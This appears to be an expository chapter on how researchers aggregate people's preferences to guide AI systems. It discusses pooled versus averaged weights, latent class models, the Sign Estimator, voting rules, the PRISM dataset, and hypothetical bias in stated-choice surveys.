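PRISM, a public research dataset from late 2023, drew on a wider range of people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, report that it recruited crowdworkers for geographic and demographic diversity, with census-matched samples from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant held at most seven conversations, which limited each person's influence on the data. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people, who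 were born in 75 countries and lived in 35.

The sample covers many countries but has few participants from most of them. If the participants were spread evenly, each country would have about 40, and a percentage for one country would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. Most countries probably have fewer, because the two census-matched samples take up a larger share. The dataset is therefore much more useful for showing that people in different places want different things than for estimating what people want in a particular country, such as Kenya or Chile.

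Matching the census also leaves out relevant characteristics, such as familiarity with language models. Only 10% of the participants said they were not familiar with them. People who avoid chatbots may have stronger views about what chatbots should be allowed to do, and weighting by age and sex would not recover those views if the few who took part are not typical of the group. Participants also chose what to write about, within broad categories such as values or controversial topics, so the makeup of the sample affected the questions as well as the ratings.

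Keeping a sample together is also difficult. Chen and colleagues report that a follow-up study two years later re-recruited 530 PRISM participants, well under half of the original group. If people who still enjoyed using chatbots were more likely to return, a comparison over time would show preferences changing even if nobody had changed their mind.

Some developers train models on written principles as well as comparisons, which raises the same problem about who writes the principles. Conitzer and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced this method, known as constitutional AI, described their own choice of principles as fairly ad hoc. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, and trained an experimental model on the result. A random sample of that size would be enough to estimate support for each principle among American adults to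 within about three percentage points. But even a perfect sample of Americans would leave out most of the people who use or are affected by a chatbot available around the world.

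## What one set of weights means when people disagree

Even a perfect sample contains people who want different things. Researchers usually respond by fitting one set of weights to everybody's answers together, which is called a pooled estimate. This estimate can differ from the average of people's preferences, and the two sometimes favour opposite options, but they are easy to confuse.

Suppose 70% of a population prefers patient A by 1 unit of attractiveness, and the other 30% prefers patient B by 5 units. Under the logit model, people in the first group choose A 73% of the time and people in the second choose B 99% of the time. The share of answers in favour of A is

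0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

or 51%, so the pooled estimate puts A ahead by about 0.06 units. The average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, which puts B well ahead. A larger sample would not help, because these figures already describe the whole population.

### Why strong preferences count for less

Once someone is nearly certain to choose an option, their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. If the minority preferred B by 50 units instead of 5, the share choosing A would fall only from 51.4% to 51.2%, but the population would prefer B by 14.3 units on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that there is no limit to how much a population can lose, on average, when an AI system follows the pooled estimate.

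Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for surveys in which the differences between options follow a normal distribution. The pooled estimate is then proportional to an average in which each person counts according to p(1 − p), averaged over the questions. This quantity, which also measured the information in an answer, is largest for people whose answers are hard to predict. With one attribute and a standard deviation of 1, somebody with a weight of 5 moves the pooled estimate only 1.8 times as much as somebody with a weight of 1. The formula implies that a person's influence levels off at about 1.9 times that of somebody with a weight of 1, although Aouad and colleagues write that people with extremely strong preferences drop out altogether.

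When there are several attributes, pooling also distorts the ratios between weights. Suppose half of respondents give a patient's expected benefit a weight of 2 and distance from the hospital a weight of −1, because aftercare is harder for remote patients. The other half ignore benefit and give distance a weight of 1, because remote patients have fewer alternatives. The average weights are 1 for benefit and 0 for distance. But the second half have smaller weights, so their answers are less predictable and count for more in the pooled estimate. By the formula, the pooled weight on distance is positive and about 23% as large as the weight on benefit, which favours remote patients.

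### Can one person's units be compared with another's?

The average of −0.8 is meaningful only if a unit means the same thing for everybody, and many economists and philosophers doubt that choices can show this. The size of a weight depends on noise in the answers as well as on strength of feeling, so the minority may care deeply about B or may have paid more attention to the survey than the majority did.

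Aouad and colleagues defend averaging with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, that society treats people symmetrically, and that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society must then rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. However, treating people symmetrically already requires putting their utilities on a common scale. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the theorem concerns preferences over gambles, whereas their utilities describe outcomes that involve no risk.

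If utilities cannot be compared between people, there is no way to convert one group's units into the other's. B has the higher average if one minority unit is worth one majority unit, but A does if it is worth less than about 0.47. Pooling the data doesn't avoid the problem, since the pooled estimate is based on the assumption that everybody has the same weights and the same amount of noise. A vote can still combine each person's ranking of the options, and in this case A would win by 70 to 30 if people voted without error. Alternatively, a researcher can give everybody the same scale by convention, but this is a decision about fairness that cannot be made from the data alone.

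### Letting the weights vary

Researchers who still want an average can estimate how preferences vary in two standard ways. Both work best when each person answers several questions, because repeated answers help show whether people have different preferences. If everybody had the same 51% chance of choosing A, about half would answer two equivalent questions differently, compared with only 28% in the divided population, where most people's answers reflect their group.

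Mixed logit assumes that weights vary continuously across the population, usually along a normal curve, and estimates the curve's mean and standard deviation. For each candidate curve, the computer draws many sets of weights from it, calculates the probability of each person's answers under each set, and averages the results. It then adjusts the curve until the answers are as probable as possible.

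The estimates depend on the shape assumed for the distribution of weights. If the weight on a year of life has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a normal curve implies that 16% of people prefer patients with fewer years to gain. A researcher can choose a curve that excludes negative weights, but then can't learn from the survey whether anybody has them. A normal curve also can't represent a majority with weak preferences and an opposing minority with strong ones, because it always puts the average and the majority on the same side. If each person in the example answered only once, mixed logit would therefore also put the average on A's side.

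Latent class models instead assume that the population consists of a few classes of respondent, and that everyone in a class has the same weights. The researcher estimates the weights and the size of each class together, without knowing who belongs to which, and can then calculate the probability that a given person belongs to each class. In the divided population, somebody who chooses B in three equivalent questions has a 96% chance of belonging to the minority. A two-class model could recover both groups if each person answered at least three such questions. The strength of the minority's preference would still be difficult to measure, because a preference of 5 units produces 99.3% agreement and a preference of 7 produces 99.9%.

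Researchers usually choose the number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the model fits better and rises with every extra weight, so lower is better. In their experiment on AI ethics principles, Carroll and colleagues got a BIC of 12,403 for the pooled logit model and 12,148 for a model with four classes, which also scored better than the versions with three and five. The four classes made up 13%, 32%, 47% and 8% of participants. The first cared mainly about privacy, and the second gave moderate weight to nearly every principle. The third, which the researchers call ethically disengaged, had weights close to zero, and the fourth cared intensely about avoiding harm.

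The next table compares the pooled weights with the average of the four classes' weights, counting each class in proportion to its size. All the weights are relative to solidarity, which has a weight of zero.

| Principle | Pooled weight | Average across classes | Weight in the 8% class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Transparency | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
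| Trust | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Responsibility | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Averaging the weights across classes moves avoiding harm from fifth place in the pooled ranking to third, and transparency from third to fifth. The 8% class supplies two thirds of the average weight on avoiding harm, but the strength of its members' preference barely shows in the pooled model. The averages are also larger than the pooled weights, because the pooled model treats disagreement as noise and shrinks the weights. If a unit of weight means the same thing in every class, a designer who relied on the pooled ranking might therefore give too little attention to avoiding harm.

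The largest class, whose members favoured only responsibility, is hard to interpret. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who click almost at random also have weights near zero, so some members may have been inattentive. Chinese participants were the most likely to belong to this class, but they also came from a different survey platform than everyone else, which makes it harder to tell a cultural difference from a difference in recruitment.

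Carroll and colleagues also tried mixed logit but rejected it because it fitted worse than the pooled model, with a log-likelihood of −6,227 compared with −6,151. The pooled model is the special case of mixed logit in which everyone has the same weights, so a properly fitted mixed logit should do at least as well. The fitting procedure may have failed to find the best fit, so the result is weak evidence that people fall into types instead of varying continuously.

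### Classes as moral uncertainty

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, used latent classes to represent an AI system's uncertainty about morality. They started from a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill for acting when one doesn't know which moral theory is right. In its simplest form, the decision-maker scores each action under each theory, multiplies the score by their confidence in the theory, and chooses the action with the highest total. Martinho and colleagues replaced the theories with classes of respondents and the confidence with each class's share of the population:

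score of an action = sum over classes of (share of class × attractiveness of the action to that class)

Martinho and colleagues used data from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each made 16 choices for or against a transport scheme. Each scheme would raise or lower vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. The researchers settled on a model with three classes of respondents. About 14% cared mainly about tax, 22% cared mainly about travel time, and 65% wanted improvements in everything, especially fewer injuries. Models with four or more classes had a better BIC, but the researchers thought they would be too hard to interpret.

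One possible scheme would cut tax and travel time but cause 100 more serious injuries and five more deaths a year. According to the estimated weights, it would get support in about 92% of answers from the tax class, 60% from the time class and 3% from the largest class. The decision rule rejects the scheme because the largest class's size and strong opposition dominate the total.

To test whether the classes mattered, Martinho and colleagues generated 5,000 random pairs of schemes and compared the three-class rule with a pooled model. The two gave different results for 85 pairs, or 1.7%, and ranked the original 16 schemes identically. The difference is small, but a transport ministry would probably care more about which schemes it affected. In one pair, the pooled model selected a scheme that saved time but was less safe, while the three-class rule selected a safer but more expensive one.

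A class's share of the population is also a questionable substitute for confidence in a moral theory. If 65% of commuters put road safety first, it doesn't follow that an AI system has a 65% chance of being right to do the same. The rule makes more sense as a compromise between people, but it still adds up the utilities of different classes, so it faces the same objection as any average.

### Counting answers instead of fitting probabilities

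Mixed logit and latent class models require a record of which answers came from the same person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, note that companies typically don't keep labellers' identities when they collect comparisons for training language models. Aouad and colleagues designed their Sign Estimator for data without these identities. It replaces one step in training a reward model.

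Ordinary training fits the weights by maximum likelihood. The Sign Estimator instead uses them only to predict which option in each pair the labeller chose. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, however strongly the weights favour the predicted option, and the estimator looks for the weights with the highest total. Finding the exact maximum can take far too long, so the researchers replace the jump between −1 and 1 with a smooth curve and make it steeper as training proceeds.

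The method assumes that preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every group that differs from it in one direction, an equally large group differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. If so, the option with the higher average utility gets more than half of the answers, and weights that predict the majority's choice on every pair also rank options by average utility. The normal distributions common in mixed logit meet this condition, as does the earlier example about distance from the hospital. In that example, most answers favour the patient with the greater expected benefit, whatever the distances, so the Sign Estimator would correctly give distance no weight.

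However, the preferences in the original example with patients A and B are not symmetric. A gets 51% of the answers, so the Sign Estimator would also choose A. The estimator corrects the distortion from pooling when preferences are balanced around the average, but it can't detect a minority with unusually strong preferences.

The method is also somewhat less precise. Aouad and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of answers. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many answers, instead of the usual four. The method estimates the ratios between weights but not their overall size, so a company would still have to decide how strongly to train the chatbot on those weights.

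Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot response over another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each simulated person, treated the average of those weights as the true weights, and then tried to recover them from sampled choices. They measured the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 0° for a perfect estimate and around 90° for a random one. The error was 63° with ordinary training and 41° with the Sign Estimator.

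The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from 11.6% to 8.2%, a reduction of 29%. The Sign Estimator also did better than latent class models with two, three or five classes, even though those models were given information about which answers came from the same person. The Sign Estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between simulated people.

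These results are encouraging, given that the data didn't fully satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the "true" preferences came from a language model, and Abdel Haq and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini badly misjudged how people trade income against longer life. If it also makes simulated people more alike or more evenly balanced than real ones, the results could be better or worse than they would be with real people.

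### What single answers cannot reveal

Aouad and colleagues say that recovering the average preference from such comparisons is impossible in general, but Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough. The results differ because Ge and colleagues require each person's weights to have the same overall length, which puts everybody on the same scale. One group can still feel five times as strongly as another about a particular pair of patients, but only if it cares less about other considerations, and answers to other questions then help reveal the difference. No group can care more than another about everything. Ge and colleagues also assume that attractiveness is a weighted sum of known features and that the researcher can ask about any combination of differences between options.

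Even under these assumptions, one answer per person cannot show how preferences vary around the average. In one hypothetical population, everybody cares only about age, and half favour the young and half the old. In another, everybody cares only about drinking, and half favour drinkers. Every possible question splits both populations 50–50, so a survey with one question per person can't distinguish them, however many people take part. A survey that asks each person two questions about age can, because people in the first population will consistently favour the young or the old, while in the second their two answers will be unrelated.

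Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given a large enough sample. One comparison per person is enough if people also say whether their preference is strong or weak. A company could therefore learn much more about disagreement by recording which answers came from the same labeller, without paying for more answers.

The variation matters to anyone who cares about inequality as well as the average. Ge and colleagues consider a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. Suppose one policy has an average utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and another has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the multiple is one half, the first policy scores 0.45 and the second 0.75, so the second ranks higher. A researcher with only one answer per person could estimate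 the averages but not the standard deviations.

Pairwise comparisons can also hide how people rank larger sets of options. If half of a population ranks three policies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, but nobody puts B first. Every pair also splits evenly if all six possible rankings are equally common, but then a third of people put B first. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows that pairwise comparisons are enough if preferences have a suitable structure, for example if each person's ranking follows from their own ideal point on a shared left–right scale.

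Some disagreement has little to do with values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) cites evidence that labellers often disagree because a prompt is vague, they like different styles of response, or they react differently to refusals. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) points out that people can also be torn about a single case. Labellers who read a vague request in two ways need a clearer question, and averaging their answers may produce a response that suits neither reading.

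### Letting individual models vote

Researchers can also fit a separate model to each person and let the models vote. Noothigattu and colleagues tried this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), fitting a version of Thurstone's model to the choices of each of 1.3 million self-selected visitors to the Moral Machine. A car couldn't evaluate over a million models before a crash, so they averaged the visitors' weights into one summary model. They proved that, under this summary, a broad class of voting rules would choose whichever option has the highest average attractiveness. The car can then calculate that average instead of holding a vote, but this brings back the problem of comparing people's units. Martinho and colleagues object that such averaging may also neglect minority preferences.

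Lee and colleagues kept the individual models separate in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations built models of how they thought the charity should distribute donations. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings using the Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher it ranks, and recommended those with the most points. Keeping the models separate is practical when there are a few dozen of them and a dispatcher has several minutes to decide. People who know the charity's work also have time to correct a model that misrepresents them.

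Voting avoids comparing how strongly people feel, but it needs a reasonably accurate model of each voter. If somebody has a weight of 0.2 on an attribute and answers 28 questions, the estimated weight will have the wrong sign about 30% of the time. If everyone had that same weight, they would appear to vote about 70–30. The right option would still win, but the result would show substantial disagreement where there was none.

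### Which voting rule?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Reward models already combine preferences, but in a way that few people have examined or would choose. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that standard reward training in effect carries out a Borda count. Ge and colleagues report that standard training can also rank one response above another even when every labeller prefers the second.

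Conitzer and colleagues expect explicit rules to be fairer and to win broader acceptance. They add that on factual questions, a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. But social choice theory doesn't supply one correct rule. They illustrate this with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
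| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count that gives two points for first place and one for second elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and elects A, which beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and elects B.

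The Borda result also depends on which options are available. If A drops out, B beats C by 13 to 10, although no voter has changed their mind about B and C. A reward model can have the same problem, since its ranking of two responses may depend on which other responses labellers compared.

Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that when there are three or more options, a rule for combining people's rankings can meet three conditions only by making one person a dictator. The conditions are that the rule produces a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair. Conitzer and colleagues take the usual lesson to be that the last condition has to be dropped, which still leaves many possible rules.

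Voting rules are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a short list of candidates, because a language model can give an unlimited number of answers to each prompt and nobody can rank them all. Conitzer and colleagues discuss voting on a few sample responses, on general principles or on aspects of the system's behaviour, but the result may depend on who selects the options. Voting also leaves open what limits a majority should face. In the case of patients A and B, the 70% would win under any ordinary majority rule, even if the minority had much more at stake.

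A chatbot doesn't always have to pick a single winner, though. Conitzer and colleagues suggest rules that choose a small set of answers representing different groups, which the chatbot could combine into one response. They also suggest rules that assign each answer a probability. A hospital with one kidney could use only the second kind of rule, by holding a lottery between the patients.

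## Stated priorities, imagined choices and real choices

Averages and votes take people's answers at face value, but a person's answers can conflict with each other and with what that person does. A doctor might say that age should hardly matter in allocating kidneys, choose the younger patient in almost every question of a survey, and later argue on a hospital committee for a 70-year-old whose family she has met. Her remark about age is a stated priority, a general claim about what matters. Her survey answers are imagined choices, because no patient's treatment depends on them. Her decision on the committee is a real choice. Stated priorities and imagined choices are both stated preferences, while real choices are revealed preferences. An AI system could learn to give age a quite different weight depending on which of the three it learned from.

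### Priorities and particular cases

Chen and colleagues compared people's priorities with their ratings of particular chatbot responses in the PRISM dataset. Before talking to the chatbots, participants had set sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was for a language model to be factual, safe, creative, helpful and so on. The ratings are stated preferences because participants had nothing at stake, although Chen and colleagues call them revealed preferences.

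The ratings depended heavily on features that the sliders didn't mention. Among responses to the same message, with other measured features held equal, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings added 1.9 points, and the same increase in refusal phrases subtracted 2.1.

To find out whether priorities affected ratings, Chen and colleagues first measured each attribute by simple properties of the text, such as the number of warnings for safety. When a participant's relative priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, the weight on the matching text property was on average only 0.09 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. They then measured each attribute by how strong other participants had found each model on that attribute, and the weight was 0.93 points higher for the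 same difference in priority.

People who say they care about safety therefore tend to prefer models that others consider safe, but counting warnings doesn't capture what they mean by safety. Part of the improvement may come from averaging many people's opinions, which makes the second measure less noisy. A developer who trains a chatbot on stated priorities would have to work out which features of a response make people see it as safe or factual. For example, participants tended to see longer responses as more factual, whether or not they were.

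Participants' specific requests were more informative about how they weighed specific features than their relative priorities on the sliders were. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while the slider priorities provided no detectable information about how participants weighed length.

Personal information didn't help much in predicting which of two responses a person would rate higher. A simple model with the same weights for everybody was right 65.8% of the time, and adding people's stated priorities produced no detectable improvement. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, which came from participants' written feedback on their other conversations. A more flexible model that used no personal information improved on the simple model by 1.11 points.

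People still differ in what they want. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averaged 0.23 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal curve, about one person in 11 prefers shorter responses, other things being equal. But participants had a median of six conversations each, far too few to identify those people. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

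Ellis and Huang compared written priorities with real choices in the lottery experiment described earlier. Participants had a reason to take both seriously, because each person's bonus depended on a lottery chosen by them or by one of the AI agents. An agent with no information about a person predicted 65% of their later choices. Seeing the person's past choices added nine percentage points, and reading their instructions added six.

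Two past choices could match the instructions only if they came from questions that people tended to answer differently. Two choices from easy questions, which nearly everyone answers the same way, brought accuracy to only 68%. The instructions averaged 239 characters (about 40 words), so a longer interview might have closed the gap.

Choices had the biggest advantage over instructions for people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory, the standard theory of risk. Suppose somebody prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't reverse. Ellis and Huang gave people four opportunities to reverse in this way. Each reversal went with a drop of 4.1 points in the accuracy of the instructions, but only 2.6 points in the accuracy of the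 choices. Among people with no reversals, the two methods did not differ significantly.

Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Of those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. Developers can't avoid choosing between the methods by giving an AI agent both kinds of information. When the two conflicted, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, so the choice of model partly determined which kind of information the agent followed.

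### Why imagined choices differ from real ones

Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between choices in imagined cases and choices with real consequences. A respondent who sometimes clicks the wrong option by mistake adds noise, but not hypothetical bias. If respondents consistently claim to be more generous than they are when the choice is real, their answers are biased, and a larger sample will not remove the bias.

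The simplest explanation is that people don't have to follow through on imagined choices. Somebody who says they would give $50 to protect a forest doesn't have to give up anything else, so they have little reason to check their budget or think hard. They may also want to look good to the researcher or to themselves. Both effects tend to make people overstate what they would give.

Imagined cases also leave out details that would affect a real decision, and this can push answers in either direction. The description "70, light drinker" doesn't include a patient's face or his daughter in the waiting room. People who are calm tend to underestimate how much fear, pain or desire will affect their choices, a tendency psychologists call the hot–cold empathy gap.

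Some respondents misreport on purpose. A commuter who opposes a planned toll road may claim she would never pay to use it. A birdwatcher may exaggerate how much he would donate to a wetland, hoping the survey will persuade the government to protect it at other people's expense.

### The size of the bias in economics

Economists have mostly measured hypothetical bias by asking people what they would pay for something and comparing the answers with actual payments. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 such comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to obtain both amounts. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but a few very high ratios, including one of 25, raised the mean to 2.60. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, reports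 that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the stated amount. Their fitted equation gives a ratio of 1.8 for a stated payment of about $7 and 2.6 for one of about $27. They write that there is essentially no bias at $10, but the same equation gives a ratio of about 2 at that amount. Methods that asked people to choose between options or amounts showed less bias than other methods. This would support using choice experiments, but later meta-analyses disagree about whether such methods reduce bias.

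In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence on choice experiments specifically and found that results varied widely between fields.

| Field | Studies | Usual comparison with survey choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Choices that could lead to a real donation | Mixed |
| Consumer goods, mostly food | 18 | Choices that could lead to a real purchase | 11 found significant bias |
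| Health | 10 | Decisions by patients, doctors or health authorities | 7 found little or no bias |
| Transport | 14 | Actual journeys or laboratory experiments | 12 found significant bias |

The health studies may understate the gap between imagined and real choices, although their results look encouraging for a kidney survey. All ten compared the same people's imagined and real choices, and people who remember their earlier answers may try to be consistent with them. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in such comparisons, as did an environmental study reviewed by Haghani and colleagues. Most of the health studies also concerned treatments that patients might take or doctors might prescribe, rather than the allocation of organs between strangers.

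In several studies, people overstated how likely they were to buy or donate at all but made accurate trade-offs between the options. When Lusk and Schroeder compared imagined and real purchases of steak, for example, respondents exaggerated how often they would buy one, but not how much extra they would pay for a better one. This can happen in the logit model if, say, imagined money adds 1 to the attractiveness of buying any steak. Somebody who would buy a particular steak half the time in a shop would then say yes 73% of the time in a survey. But the extra 1 applies equally to every steak, so it cancels when people compare steaks.

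This kind of bias can't affect a forced choice between two patients, because respondents can't choose neither. The kidney survey would be more vulnerable to a bias that affects a single attribute. If respondents gave drinking less weight than they would in a real choice, because they didn't want to seem judgmental, that could reverse the order of the two most closely ranked patients.

Haghani and colleagues also found broad agreement that the amount of noise differs between surveys and real decisions. Ratios of weights can therefore match even when the raw weights don't, which is another reason to compare ratios.

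In transport, the bias often runs the other way. Drivers in an American road-pricing project paid considerably more to save time than surveys had suggested. Krčál and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which the imagined and real choices differed only in whether people actually had to wait. In the imagined choices, people valued avoiding the wait at 70% of what they did in the real ones. Kang and Camerer similarly found that people paid more to avoid eating unpleasant food when the choice was real. The hot–cold empathy gap is a plausible explanation, since it is hard to feel the frustration of a traffic jam while filling in a form.

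### Shocks, mice and cheating

The bias seems to be larger when a choice has a moral side. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter compared imagined and real payments for a wildlife campaign and for a voucher with no moral significance, and found significant bias only for the campaign. They suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and that a survey lets them do so without paying.

They found significant bias for the campaign but none for the voucher. They suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous and that a survey lets them do so for free.

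FeldmanHall and colleagues tested a harsher trade-off in 2012. Participants in a brain scanner could keep money or give it up to spare another person a mild electric shock, and each made both imagined and real decisions. Haghani and colleagues report that participants kept more money, and so allowed more pain, when the decisions were real. In a follow-up experiment, giving participants more detail about the imagined situation narrowed the gap. This suggests that missing detail caused at least part of the gap, so people had not simply been lying about their principles.

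Teper and colleagues found the opposite with cheating. Participants who had a real opportunity to cheat on a maths test cheated less than participants had predicted they would. A researcher who had concluded from the shock experiment that people overstate their own morality, and adjusted the cheating predictions to match, would have made them even less accurate.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) created a real version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to harm one to save five. Participants saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, and were told that a machine would shock the five unless they pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but participants didn't know that. About 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% in a separate group who only imagined the situation. The difference is about 1.0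 in log-odds, nearly as large as the effect of cancer in remission in the kidney survey.

Participants' answers to standard imagined dilemmas also failed to predict whether they would press the button. For an AI system that tries to model one person's values, this matters more than the average difference. But only about one person in six refused to press the button, so the experiment had few refusals to predict. Plunkett and Greene argued in a commentary that trolley dilemmas are better suited to studying how people think than to predicting what they will do. Results about mice also may not carry over to people.

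In the three experiments, real consequences made people more selfish about shocks, more honest than predicted about a test, and more willing to harm one animal to spare five. These results don't support a general correction factor for predicting real choices from hypothetical ones.

### Which choice is the mistake?

Economists usually treat the real choice as correct and the imagined one as biased. This makes sense when the aim is to predict behaviour. If a health service wants to know how many people will take a vaccine, the right answer is by definition the number who do, whatever their reasons.

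An AI system that is supposed to act on people's values needs to know more than what they say and choose, because the same behaviour can have different explanations. Somebody who says he would give up money to spare a stranger pain, and then keeps the money, may have discovered that he cares less about strangers than he thought, or he may have given in to temptation and regret it. Fear can have a similar effect, for example when a doctor who believes in saving the most years of life avoids a decision that might lead to a complaint. Ellis and Huang make the related point that when people who favour immediate rewards or want to make a good impression say one thing and choose another, their true preferences may be unclear.

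Real choices can contain some of the same distortions as imagined ones. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter argue that people may also give too much in experiments with real money, because contributing to a good cause feels good. But a strong feeling in the moment isn't always a distortion, since a commuter stuck in traffic knows something about delays that she didn't know when she filled in the survey.

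Researchers can sometimes find out what causes a gap between imagined and real choices by changing one condition at a time. If more detail brings the imagined choice closer to the real one, the respondent probably lacked information. If people make a different real choice when they have to commit a week in advance, temptation is a more likely explanation. These tests don't settle which choice the person would stand by.

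The best comparison also depends on what the AI system will do. In the shock experiment, the person who chose also got the money. A kidney algorithm gains nothing from its decisions, and neither do most members of the public who answer questions about it. For a rule that allocates organs between strangers, an imagined but impartial choice may therefore be a better guide than a real choice from which the chooser stood to gain.

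### Three remedies

The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 56 tests of possible remedies for this bias. Only about half compared the corrected answers with real or more realistic choices. The others checked whether the remedy changed people's answers in the expected direction, usually by lowering what they said they would pay. A remedy can pass such a test by making everybody more cautious, even if their original answers were accurate.

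The most common remedy is a cheap-talk script, a short text before the questions that describes hypothetical bias, suggests why it happens, and asks people to answer as if the choices were real. These scripts often lower the amounts people say they would pay. The evidence is weaker in studies that compare the answers with more realistic choices. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a script reduced the bias in food choices without removing it. Moser and colleagues ran an experiment with apples in which most of the reductions were not statistically significant. The scripts seem to work best on people who don't know the product well, and one study found that they helped only people who considered the questions easy.

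In a survey about payments, researchers can use a script to warn people that most respondents overstate what they would pay. But nobody knows whether respondents to a kidney survey give age too much weight or too little, and a warning in the wrong direction could create a bias. Researchers could therefore only use the script to ask respondents to imagine the case carefully.

Researchers can follow a choice with a certainty question, which asks how sure the person is, and then treat uncertain answers as refusals or give them less weight. Champ and colleagues found in a study of donations that people overstated what they would give, but the overstatement was not significant among those who were very certain of their answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would donate, but only 35 of them are very certain. If 35 people actually donate, counting only the certain answers removes the bias.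 But the researcher has to choose a cut-off for certainty and can't check it without data on real donations. Beck and colleagues compared several ways of using certainty scores and concluded that the wrong one can make the bias worse.

The method is also harder to apply to a choice between two patients, because an uncertain answer can't be treated as a refusal when refusing wasn't an option. The researcher could count uncertain answers less, but people are most uncertain about close trade-offs, which often provide the most information about the weights.

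The most direct remedy is to give the answers real consequences. In a typical experiment, people answer a series of questions about food, and the researcher then picks one at random and makes them buy what they chose. Since any question could be picked, people have a reason to answer all of them carefully. Wlömert and Eggers used a similar approach in a survey about a new music streaming service. The survey predicted respondents' behaviour five months after the launch better than an ordinary choice experiment did.

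A researcher can use this method only if they can deliver at least one of the options. For public decisions, the alternative is to convince people that their answers will influence policy. Vossler and colleagues concluded from field experiments that choice experiments can reveal people's true preferences about public goods if respondents believe they have more than a weak chance of affecting the outcome. A hospital could create that belief honestly by promising to use the survey's results in its allocation rule.

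Other remedies have a mixed record. In three of four choice experiments, asking people to swear to answer honestly didn't change what they said they would pay. Giving people a night to think about vaccine choices made their answers more consistent and lowered the amounts they said they would pay. But in a study in Africa of payments to encourage better hygiene, people given extra time said they would accept less, although later behaviour showed that answers given without extra time were already too low.

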